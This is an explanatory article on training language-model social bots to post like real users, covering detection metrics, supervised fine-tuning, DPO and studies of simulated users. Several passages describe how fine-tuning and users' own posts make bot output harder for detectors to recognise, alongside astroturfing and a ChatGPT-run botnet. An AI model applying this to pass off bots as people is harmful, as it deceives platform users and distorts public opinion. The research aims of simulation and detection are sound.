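# Social bots trained to post like people, with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

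## What is a language-model social bot, and why do people build them?

A social bot is a social media account whose posts come wholly or mostly from software. Many are harmless. During the coronavirus pandemic, for example, an account named @CoronaUpdateBot posted public health information, and companies run bots that answer customers' questions. Others pass for people, and the software behind them can now be a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. Developers can retrain the model on real posts to make its output more like what a platform's human users write.

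Researchers disagree about what the term should imply beyond automation. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines a social bot as a program that interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior", and much later work repeats this definition. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) found that social scientists used the term more loosely, for many forms of automation, though they often also required that the bot mimic humans. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) collects about two dozen definitions from research and industry and objects that many of them make bots malicious by definition. Its own definition includes only automation and what the account uses it to do: create, spread or collect content, and form or break ties with other users.

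The wider definition is more useful here because it doesn't assume that a bot resembles a human, which is what the experiments try to measure. Even so, papers often use "bot" loosely for a model that has only written posts for a dataset or a simulation and has never had an account on a live platform.

### Templates, prompts and training

The simplest bots fill in a template. *The unbearable emptiness of tweeting*, a 2017 study of Twitter accounts that posted about dental research, describes one named @semantic_bot, which tweeted a single technical paper on bone regeneration 22 times in two days. Every post began with "True or false?", followed by a word, two terms in brackets and a link, so a reader could recognise the pattern from two posts.

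An operator can instead prompt a company's existing language model, without training it further, and publish the output. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) documents 1,140 Twitter accounts that appear to have used ChatGPT in this way. The investigation began with tweets containing ChatGPT's standard refusal, which includes a statement that it is an AI language model. The accounts had apparently posted these refusals without anyone reading them first.

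Developers can train a model on posts that real users wrote, adjusting its parameters so that it picks up the platform's habits and doesn't depend on instructions alone. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoBot, a bot trained this way. Much of the published work starts from an open-weight model, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

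Surveys do not always separate prompting from training. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), for instance, contrasts bots that follow predefined scripts with bots that use language models, but does not divide the second group further. That is too coarse for judging the evidence, because a bot that prompts an unmodified model has the conspicuous writing habits of a commercial assistant.

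### Why an assistant's tweet sounds like an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole post is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token and x_T the last, and the bar means "given". To generate text, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token. After "the match was", a model might give "great" a probability of 0.3, "cancelled" 0.1 and "purple" almost nothing (the numbers are invented). Who is speaking depends only on the preceding text and on what training has made likely.

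A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of documents, including books, news, code and web forum conversations. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares a base model to an author who must keep many characters in mind, because predicting how a forum thread will continue requires some understanding of the people writing in it.

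A base model only continues text, so developers add instruction tuning, further training that makes the model answer questions and carry out the tasks in its prompt. They also reinforce helpful and accurate responses and make poor ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one of the model's many characters, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. So when someone prompts such a model for a tweet, it will probably write what a helpful assistant would write on request, rather than what a user of the platform would post. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but measurements of style also support it.

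The cleanest comparison is in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave six models roughly 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, in genres including podcasts and academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the output with the human author's next 500 words on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. Four of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, at two sizes, each with and without instruction tuning. The base versions used most features at close to human rates. The tuned models used present participial clauses (", leaning on his agility,") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns built from verbs or adjectives at one and a half to two times the human rate. GPT-4o, OpenAI's assistant model of 2024, wrote "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did. Larger models came no closer to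 human style than small ones. The tuned and untuned Llamas share their earlier training, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to anything but the tuning.

The signs of machine writing are different in tweets. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o produce tweets to compare with 11,000 human ones on eleven controversial topics. They call the model "base" GPT-4o because they had not trained it further, but it is an instruction-tuned assistant. They report each difference on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 would mean that every machine tweet exceeds every human tweet on that feature. The machine tweets had more emojis (0.92) and were longer (0.60), but had fewer mentions of other users (−0.47) and fewer links (−0.38). The nouns that make prose stiff, which Reinhart and colleagues' findings would lead one to expect, were barely more common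 than in human tweets (0.11). Asked to be casual, the model used more contractions, adverbs and first-person pronouns than people did.

Other research suggests that models also write in a narrow range of tones. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found that an unmodified version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, expressed positive emotion far more often than the people whose replies on X it was imitating. Research reviewed in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) suggests that making models better at following instructions may have reduced the variety of their vocabulary and style.

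### What the bots are for

Social scientists want stand-ins for human participants because recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some experiments on them would be unethical. Münker and colleagues, for example, trained a model on political replies from X to test whether it could replace real users in such research.

Detectors are programs that estimate whether a post or an account is human or automated. Their developers need machine-written posts to train them, but bots on real platforms seldom come with labels. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) therefore prompted models to imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, without retraining those models, and assembled 263,594 pairs of human and generated messages.

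Unlike these two purposes, commercial engagement requires an account on a live platform. The ChatGPT accounts that Yang and Menczer found were mostly promoting cryptocurrency and a few suspicious websites. The incentive is visible among ordinary users too. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored about a million LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing on a scale from 0 to 1. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. The study covers people using AI, not bots, and shows only an association. Post length and a handful of other features, chiefly the absence of links, statistically accounted for 92 per cent of that association, so readers may be responding to longer posts.

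Another reason people build social bots is covert influence. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion, often through accounts that hide who runs them. One of its methods is astroturfing, which means faking widespread support for something or opposition to it. The practice is older than language models. Ferrara and colleagues report that in the 2010 US midterm elections, bots backed some candidates and smeared their opponents with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news. Dawkins and colleagues point out that an astroturfed opinion need not be false. The posts mislead readers about how many people hold the opinion, and fact-checking them will not expose that.

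### What "human-like" can mean

These builders all want posts that resemble human ones, but they don't all want the same kind of resemblance. Calling a bot "human-like" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it passed.

One test of a social bot is whether a detector can tell its posts from human ones. The result depends as much on the detector as on the bot, because a weak detector makes any bot look good. Another test is whether readers can tell the difference, which matters most for deception. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) consider this second test easy to pass, because people routinely overlook differences in wording and emotion that software detects.

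A researcher can also compare generated and human posts without judges, by measuring their length, how often they contain emojis, and their mix of topics and emotions. Because these statistics describe a whole collection, a thousand generated posts could match a thousand human posts on every average and still vary less than posts from a real population, or have each user saying things that user would never say.

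Under the most demanding standard, the model must write what a particular user or community actually wrote. Münker and colleagues set a task of this kind. They showed a model three of a user's past replies with the tweets they answered, then a fourth tweet without the user's real reply. However, their similarity scores compare the average of all the generated replies with the average of all the real ones, so they measure how well the model matched the population rather than each user.

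In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six commercial and open models, all available in January 2026, samples from 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles and had them write new reviews imitating each person. A separate program measured differences in style between texts to test whether each new review fell within the range typical of a single author. Most of the models wrote largely in their own style. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the reviewers' styles, but it copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves, and a style score alone cannot distinguish copying from imitation.

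These standards can conflict. Pagan and colleagues adapted nine open-weight models to imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and the versions that a classifier found hardest to recognise were less similar in meaning to what the real users had said. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 would be identical. They also had each model write twenty candidate replies to a post. The candidate closest in meaning to the real reply was also the one that looked most human to a classifier in only about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent by chance. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence that a social scientist's simulation of opinions is good.

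### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Most of the results on detection come as one of three numbers. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 accounts, 100 of them social bots, with these results:

| | Labelled bot | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bots | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Humans | 30 | 870 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, here (60 + 870) / 1,000, or 93 per cent. A program that labelled every account human would score 90 per cent and catch no bots. When one class is rare, accuracy mostly depends on how well the detector classifies the common one.

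Bots are usually less common than human accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. Ng and Carley found an average of about 20 per cent across seven events, rising to 43 per cent around US elections, but their labels also came from a detector and include its errors.

The F1 score concentrates on one class. It combines precision, the share of accounts labelled as bots that really are bots (60 of 90, or 0.67), with recall, the share of bots that the detector catches (60 of 100, or 0.60). F1 is their harmonic mean:

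F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, and the program that calls everyone human gets an F1 of 0 for bots. The score depends on which class it describes. F1 for the humans in the same table is 0.96, but the program that calls everyone human gets 0.95. Kong and colleagues treat humans as the positive class, and they report both F1 and accuracy because their classes are unbalanced.

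Many experiments, including the one by Pagan and colleagues, test on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. This makes accuracy easy to interpret but less representative of conditions on a platform. With the same error rates, the detector in the table would score about 78 per cent on a balanced set, and 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots. If one account in ten were a bot, that share would fall to 67 per cent. On a platform of a million accounts with that mix, the detector would wrongly flag 30,000 people. Ferrara and colleagues call this the worst kind of error, since a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user.

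Most detectors give each text a score, and both measures require someone to choose a cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this choice. The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged at each cut-off. The area beneath it equals the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

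The proportion of bots does not affect AUROC, which makes it convenient for comparing studies but means a platform cannot use it to estimate how many of its flagged accounts would belong to people. It also matters whether a detector scores single messages or whole accounts, because an account contains far more text than one short post. Trokhymovych and colleagues do both, averaging the scores of all of a user's messages to judge the account.

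## How does fine-tuning on real posts teach a model to write like a platform's users?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes chosen example texts more probable. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now comes from one platform's users. Developers usually pair each post with information about its author, because a model trained only on the posts would learn to write like an average of all the users.

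### A training example

To train EvoBot, Kong and colleagues took human accounts from a Twitter dataset and had another language model write a short summary of each account's profile and past tweets. The same model summarised the account's neighbours, the users connected to it by following. The input is the two summaries and an instruction, and the target is a sample of the user's real tweets. In an invented example, the input describes a nurse who complains about late trains and whose neighbours mostly discuss football, and the target is a few of the nurse's own tweets. The input includes neighbours because people react to the accounts around them, and the researchers wanted a bot that would fit into a community as well as resemble a person.

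In this set-up, the summary and the target come from the same tweet history, so the summary can give away part of what the model has to predict. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*. Their model had to predict a user's reply to a post or news article, given up to 29 of that user's earlier replies and the posts they answered. In some versions, it also received a biography that another model had written without access to the target reply.

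The input can also describe a group instead of a person. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to produce the real next comment in a discussion, given the thread and the name of the next commenter's community.

### The loss for one post

The training program needs a number for how far the model is from predicting the real post. It uses the negative log-likelihood:

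L = −log p(x₁, …, x_T | c) = −[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Here c is the input, x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the real post, and the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. In this invented example the post has three tokens:

| | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
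|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Whole post | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.072 | 2.63 |

Training has made the post 7.2 times as probable. The program averages the loss over many examples and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that average.

The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, the loss pushes the real token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. In the example, the third token starts with an upward push of 0.9 and the second with 0.5. Corrections are therefore largest where the model's predictions differ most from what users write. A model trained as an assistant, for instance,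 gets a large correction when it assigns high probability to a full sentence and the real reply is "LOL". The end of a post also counts as a token, so the model learns when to stop.

This is why length and form are the easiest things to learn. The version of Qwen3 that Schwager and colleagues tested wrote English replies 1.62 times as long as the real ones before SFT and 0.93 times as long afterwards. Ghaffari and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. (In the example above, it falls from 4.6 to 2.4.) Their community-specific models had 16 to 34 per cent lower perplexity on Reddit comments than the unmodified model, and the mix of positive and negative feeling in their output was roughly three to four times closer to that of real comments. But a single model trained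 on all the communities together had 22 per cent lower perplexity, so much of what the models learned was how people write on Reddit generally.

The model learns slang, topics and typical stances in the same way. If most users who fit a summary oppose a policy, the model becomes more likely to write words opposing it after that kind of summary.

### What the loss leaves out

SFT trains the model only on posts that people wrote, so the data contains no examples of what to avoid. Other tokens lose probability only because they did not come next in the post, and the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on a close synonym or on a phrase no user would write. During training, the model also predicts each token from the human-written text before it, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, as it must when it generates a post.

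The loss also doesn't measure meaning. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a user might write "not a good start" or "bad idea" to express the same disagreement, but only the phrase in the data counts as correct. They compared several ways of simulating users on six datasets, including news comments, book reviews and emails, and had a language model score how well each response matched the real one in stance, emotion and similar qualities. SFT came last, behind even the unmodified model. Its responses copied the users' tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side. The researchers' own method had an advantage because they had trained it towards the same kind of score, but that can't explain why SFT did worse than no training.

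One of the five sample replies in Schwager and colleagues' paper shows the same failure. Someone on X complains about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user answers "Story of my life." The unmodified model wrote "That is annoying." The fine-tuned one wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", which sounds more like X but reverses the user's attitude. In the other four samples, the fine-tuned reply was closer in meaning to the real one. Across the whole English test set, SFT made replies slightly closer in meaning to the real ones. It made almost no difference in German. In Luxembourgish, it corrected the length of the replies but made their meaning less similar for all three models tested. The researchers suspect that the models, which were all small, were too weak in Luxembourgish before fine-tuning. The three datasets also differ in more than language, so the comparison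 is rough.

The loss rewards covering the examples. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, a model that rules out something users write incurs a very large loss, while leaving a little probability on things nobody writes adds almost nothing. This gives some protection to minority views, but much less to rare ones. Suppose one reply in ten supports a policy and the model gives such replies only a tenth of their true share. Its average loss is then 0.14 above the minimum. If one reply in a thousand supports the policy, the same tenfold underestimate adds only 0.0014, so correcting it reduces the loss by about a hundredth as much.

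Researchers also filter out smaller communities and infrequent posters before training, usually for good practical reasons. Ghaffari and colleagues collected data from 112 communities but trained and scored their community-specific models only on the ten largest in each grouping. Schwager and colleagues excluded users with fewer than four replies because little can be inferred from such a short history. Neither study provides much evidence of how well the method works for people who seldom post.

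The formula doesn't measure truth or decency either. If users repeat a rumour in a thousand posts, the model gets a thousand examples of it, written in the style its developers want it to learn. What the model learns depends on which posts someone removed before training. The Luxembourgish comments, for instance, came from a news site whose moderators had already excluded abusive ones. A developer who filters out every insult will get a politer model, but it will write less like the platform's users.

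### BluePrint and the Silicon Society Cookbook

A public dataset lets researchers run this kind of training on several models and compare them. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) assembles 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, from posts about the 2025 Canadian election. The users had not explicitly consented to research use. To avoid modelling individuals, the researchers converted each user's posts into numerical representations of their content and style, averaged them, and grouped users with similar averages. One version of the dataset has 25 groups, including scientific communities, sports fans and political camps. Each example is a thread that ends with a group member's action, such as a post, like or follow.

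Fine-tuning improved the models' imitation of users' writing much more than their prediction of users' actions. The researchers compared the 100 most characteristic terms in real posts with the 100 in generated ones. For an unmodified Qwen2.5 model, about 1 per cent of the combined terms appeared in both lists, and after fine-tuning about 12 or 13 per cent did. People asked to pick the human post from a pair were right 71.9 per cent of the time against the best model without fine-tuning and 56.0 per cent against the best fine-tuned one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The F1 score for predicting a user's next action rose only from 0.33 to about 0.35. These automatic measurements cover only five of the 25 groups. The data are only in English, probably lean left, and include automated accounts that were not separated from human ones, so a model trained on them may be learning partly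 from other bots.

Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, used BluePrint to populate simulated social networks. They fine-tuned 25 versions of each of four open-weight models, one version for each group of users. Then they checked whether training the models to write like these users had also brought the models' opinions closer to people's.

For this they used a benchmark from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. It contains multiple-choice questions from 20 surveys and experiments, and a model has to predict what share of a human group chose each answer. The score is

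S = 100 × (1 − d(humans, model) / d(humans, uniform))

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and "uniform" means an equal share for every answer. If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, d is 0.1 for the model and 0.2 for the uniform guess, and the score is 50. (The benchmark itself averages the denominator over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything below 0 is worse than the uniform guess. The best of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 40.80.

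The *Cookbook* models scored far lower:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After: mean of 25 versions | Change | Standard deviation across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | −34.87 | −26.87 | +8.00 | 11.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | −3.42 | 1.78 | +5.20 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.14 | +1.20 | 4.51 |
| Minitaur 8B | 13.23 | 12.46 | −0.77 | 1.56 |

The average rose for three models, but Qwen remained much worse than a uniform guess, and Llama's gain was small compared with the variation among its 25 versions. Minitaur, a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had already trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments, did not improve with fine-tuning on Bluesky posts. Before any fine-tuning on posts, it scored about 13 points better than plain Llama, a larger difference than any gain in the table. Records of people answering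 questions therefore seem to be much better training material than their posts for predicting how people answer questions.

A weighted mixture of the 25 Minitaur versions scored 17.08 on the benchmark, compared with 14.60 for the best single version. Having many specialised models may therefore be useful, although the researchers chose the weights to fit that benchmark. They also warn that higher scores were not associated with more human-sounding text.

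### Describing a user instead of training on users

Most simulations skip the training and put a persona description in the prompt. This is cheap, and changing the person takes only a new description, but the results depend heavily on its wording. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned respondents to a US election survey into personas on a simulated version of Twitter. The personas exaggerated the respondents' preference for their own party by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and almost none of them followed anyone from the other side. When the researchers deleted the statements about party, vote, and which groups the persona loved or hated, cross-party following rose to near the rates in real political networks, but no version matched all the real figures at once.

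Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records what people think about an issue but not how much they care, and that putting the answers in a prompt turns each one into an instruction that always applies. Real posts show how often someone brings up a subject, which is a reason to train on them or at least include them in the prompt. This advantage is smaller when researchers select the posts by topic, as BluePrint's did with political keywords.

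Schwager and colleagues tested these options against each other. The table gives the distance in meaning between the predicted and the real reply for Llama 3.1 in English, where lower is better:

| Information about the user | Prompting only | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Giving an untrained model only a user's biography is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, and it also led to replies that were nearly five times too long. Giving the model the user's earlier replies works far better, and brings it close to a fine-tuned model that has no information about the user. After SFT, it hardly matters which kind of information the model gets. Fine-tuning therefore has the clearest advantage when there is little or no history for the person being imitated. A developer who has plenty of someone's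 posts can get most of the benefit by giving them to the untrained model.

The *Cookbook* comparison favours training more strongly, but it tested prompting in its weaker form, with persona descriptions and no sample posts. A classifier recognised threads by the prompted Qwen model 99.99 per cent of the time and those by its fine-tuned versions 95.3 per cent of the time. Whatever their personas, the prompted agents also all gave the same initial answers to two of the three survey questions, and they changed their answers about a quarter as often as the fine-tuned agents. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues had no human baseline for these opinions and don't claim that the fine-tuned simulation is more realistic.

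Instruction tuning probably accounts for some of that uniformity. Hu and colleagues found that it helps models predict answers when people mostly agree and hurts when opinion is divided. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) likewise reports that instruction tuning makes simulated participants too alike. The paper's model, Chiron, was trained on human responses from 63 social science studies. On 15 other studies, its error in predicting the spread of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for leading general-purpose models.

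Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, fine-tuned two small models on posts and dialogues labelled by personality and found that they played a given personality no better than the originals did. This evidence is weak because the language models that judged the results often disagreed with one another.

Pagan and colleagues provide a stronger objection. They added one technique at a time and measured how easily a classifier could recognise the output. Persona descriptions made almost no difference or made the output slightly easier to recognise. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning, added last on top of these, made several instruction-tuned models harder to recognise but some base models considerably easier.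 One plausible reason is that an instruction-tuned model has an assistant's style to unlearn, while a base model that already has good examples in its prompt has much less to gain.

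## How does preference optimisation change the fine-tuned model?

SFT gives a model thousands of posts to copy but none to avoid. Preference optimisation supplies both, using pairs of outputs for the same input with one marked as better. For the invented nurse who complains about late trains, the better post might be "late again. of course" and the worse one "Another train delay today! Sending patience to all my fellow commuters". Training makes the better post more likely relative to the worse one.

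Preference optimisation used to take two steps. Developers trained a reward model to score outputs in line with people's choices, then used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to make the language model write outputs with high scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that pursues the same goal with a single loss computed directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In one of their tests, models summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The DPO model's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for reinforcement learning. EvoBot and the simulated social network in *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) both imitate social media users and apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

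### From choices to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two things. It assumes that every post y written for an input x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward. The chance that someone prefers post 1 to post 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

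With equal rewards, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

The model should write posts with high rewards, but it should also stay close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Otherwise it might find some strange text with a high reward and write nothing else. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, the goal is to maximise

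average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over posts generated by π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to posts, and it grows as π assigns more probability to posts that the reference model would rarely generate. The number β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

This problem has an exact solution:

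π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, multiplies each post's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible posts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because, for any input, the goal above can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z(x), and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

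Nobody can compute Z(x), because it covers every post that anyone could write. Solving the formula for the reward avoids the problem:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both posts in a pair respond to the same input, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What is left expresses the chance of each choice through the two models' probabilities alone. The last step puts the model in training in place of π* and takes the negative logarithm of the chance it gives to the choice that the ranker actually made. The result is the DPO loss:

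L = −log σ(β [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − β [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred post (the winner), y_l is the rejected one (the loser), and the whole expression inside σ is the margin. The change in a post's log-probability, multiplied by β, serves as the reward.

### A pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1. The reference model gives the preferred post a log-probability of −40 and the rejected post −42. The table shows two possible results of training:

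| | Preferred post | Rejected post | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | −38 | −45 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Result B | −41 | −50 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. In result A, the log-probability of the preferred post has risen by 2 and that of the rejected post has fallen by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. As the developer wanted, the preferred post has become about 7 times as probable and the rejected post about one-twentieth as probable.

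Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred post up and that of the rejected post down, with a strength of β · σ(−margin). This strength is 0.05 at the start and falls to 0.038 once the margin reaches 0.5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less effect. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes an output more likely when it actually wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply. A margin of 0.5 implies that the preferred post wins 62 per cent of comparisons, which would be right if 62 out of 100 people chose it. But when the data contain only one verdict on a pair, the preferred post has won every comparison, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps pushing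 the margin up, though less strongly as it grows.

### Why SFT comes first, and what beta controls

The formula for π* shows how the result depends on the reference model. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a model can write only three posts, and that post C has a reward of 1 while A and B have 0:

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best model, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
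| Best model, β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Best model, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

A high β keeps the model near its starting point, while a low β lets the ranker's preferences outweigh almost everything else. In the loss, β also determines how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. A margin of 0.5 requires a combined change of 5 in the two log-probabilities when β is 0.1, but only 1 when β is 0.5.

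At every β, post A remains twice as likely as post B, because their rewards are equal. In general, when the ranker scores posts equally, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes like an assistant, DPO will in theory preserve those habits except where the preference pairs favour posts without them. SFT makes the reference model write like the platform's users before DPO begins. It also makes good posts likely enough to appear among the candidates when developers build pairs from the model's own output.

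The DPO recipe from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues draws both outputs in each pair from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the pairs. Huang and colleagues also use their SFT model as the reference. In EvoBot, Kong and colleagues repeat DPO over several rounds and measure drift from the previous round's model, so β limits how far the bot moves in each round but not its total drift from the original model.

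### When the preferred post becomes less likely

Result B in the earlier table has the lower loss, but the preferred post's log-probability has fallen from −40 to −41, which leaves the post with about 37 per cent of its original probability. The loss improved because the rejected post's log-probability fell by 8, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever probability the two posts lose goes to other posts. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other posts are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

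They produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

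They explain this by how a model represents words. The model picks the next token by comparing a list of numbers that summarises the text so far with a similar list for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the summary in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar lists, so the subtraction removes much of what makes "No" negative, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

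The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama 3 refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in order to favour another much like it. The more similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, the more the probability of the preferred answer fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this drop.

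Displacement could matter for social bots when the two posts in a preference pair are very similar. This may happen in Kong and colleagues' method, which takes both posts from the same model writing for the same user. If both posts complain about a policy in slightly different words, training could in principle make praise for the policy more likely, though this is an extrapolation from the "No" and "Never" example. Huang and colleagues keep only rejected outputs that differ from the user's real one in meaning or type of action, which should reduce the risk.

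However, their rejected outputs come from the model as it was before SFT, so the fine-tuned model may already give them a low probability. Lowering it further tends to concentrate probability on whichever token was already most likely at each position. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, calls this the squeezing effect. *ECHO* (2026), which studies how preference optimisation can shrink a model's vocabulary, notes that lowering the probability of rejected outputs can lead to repetition. A bot with this problem would repeat the same few phrases and lose some of the variety it learned from real posts.

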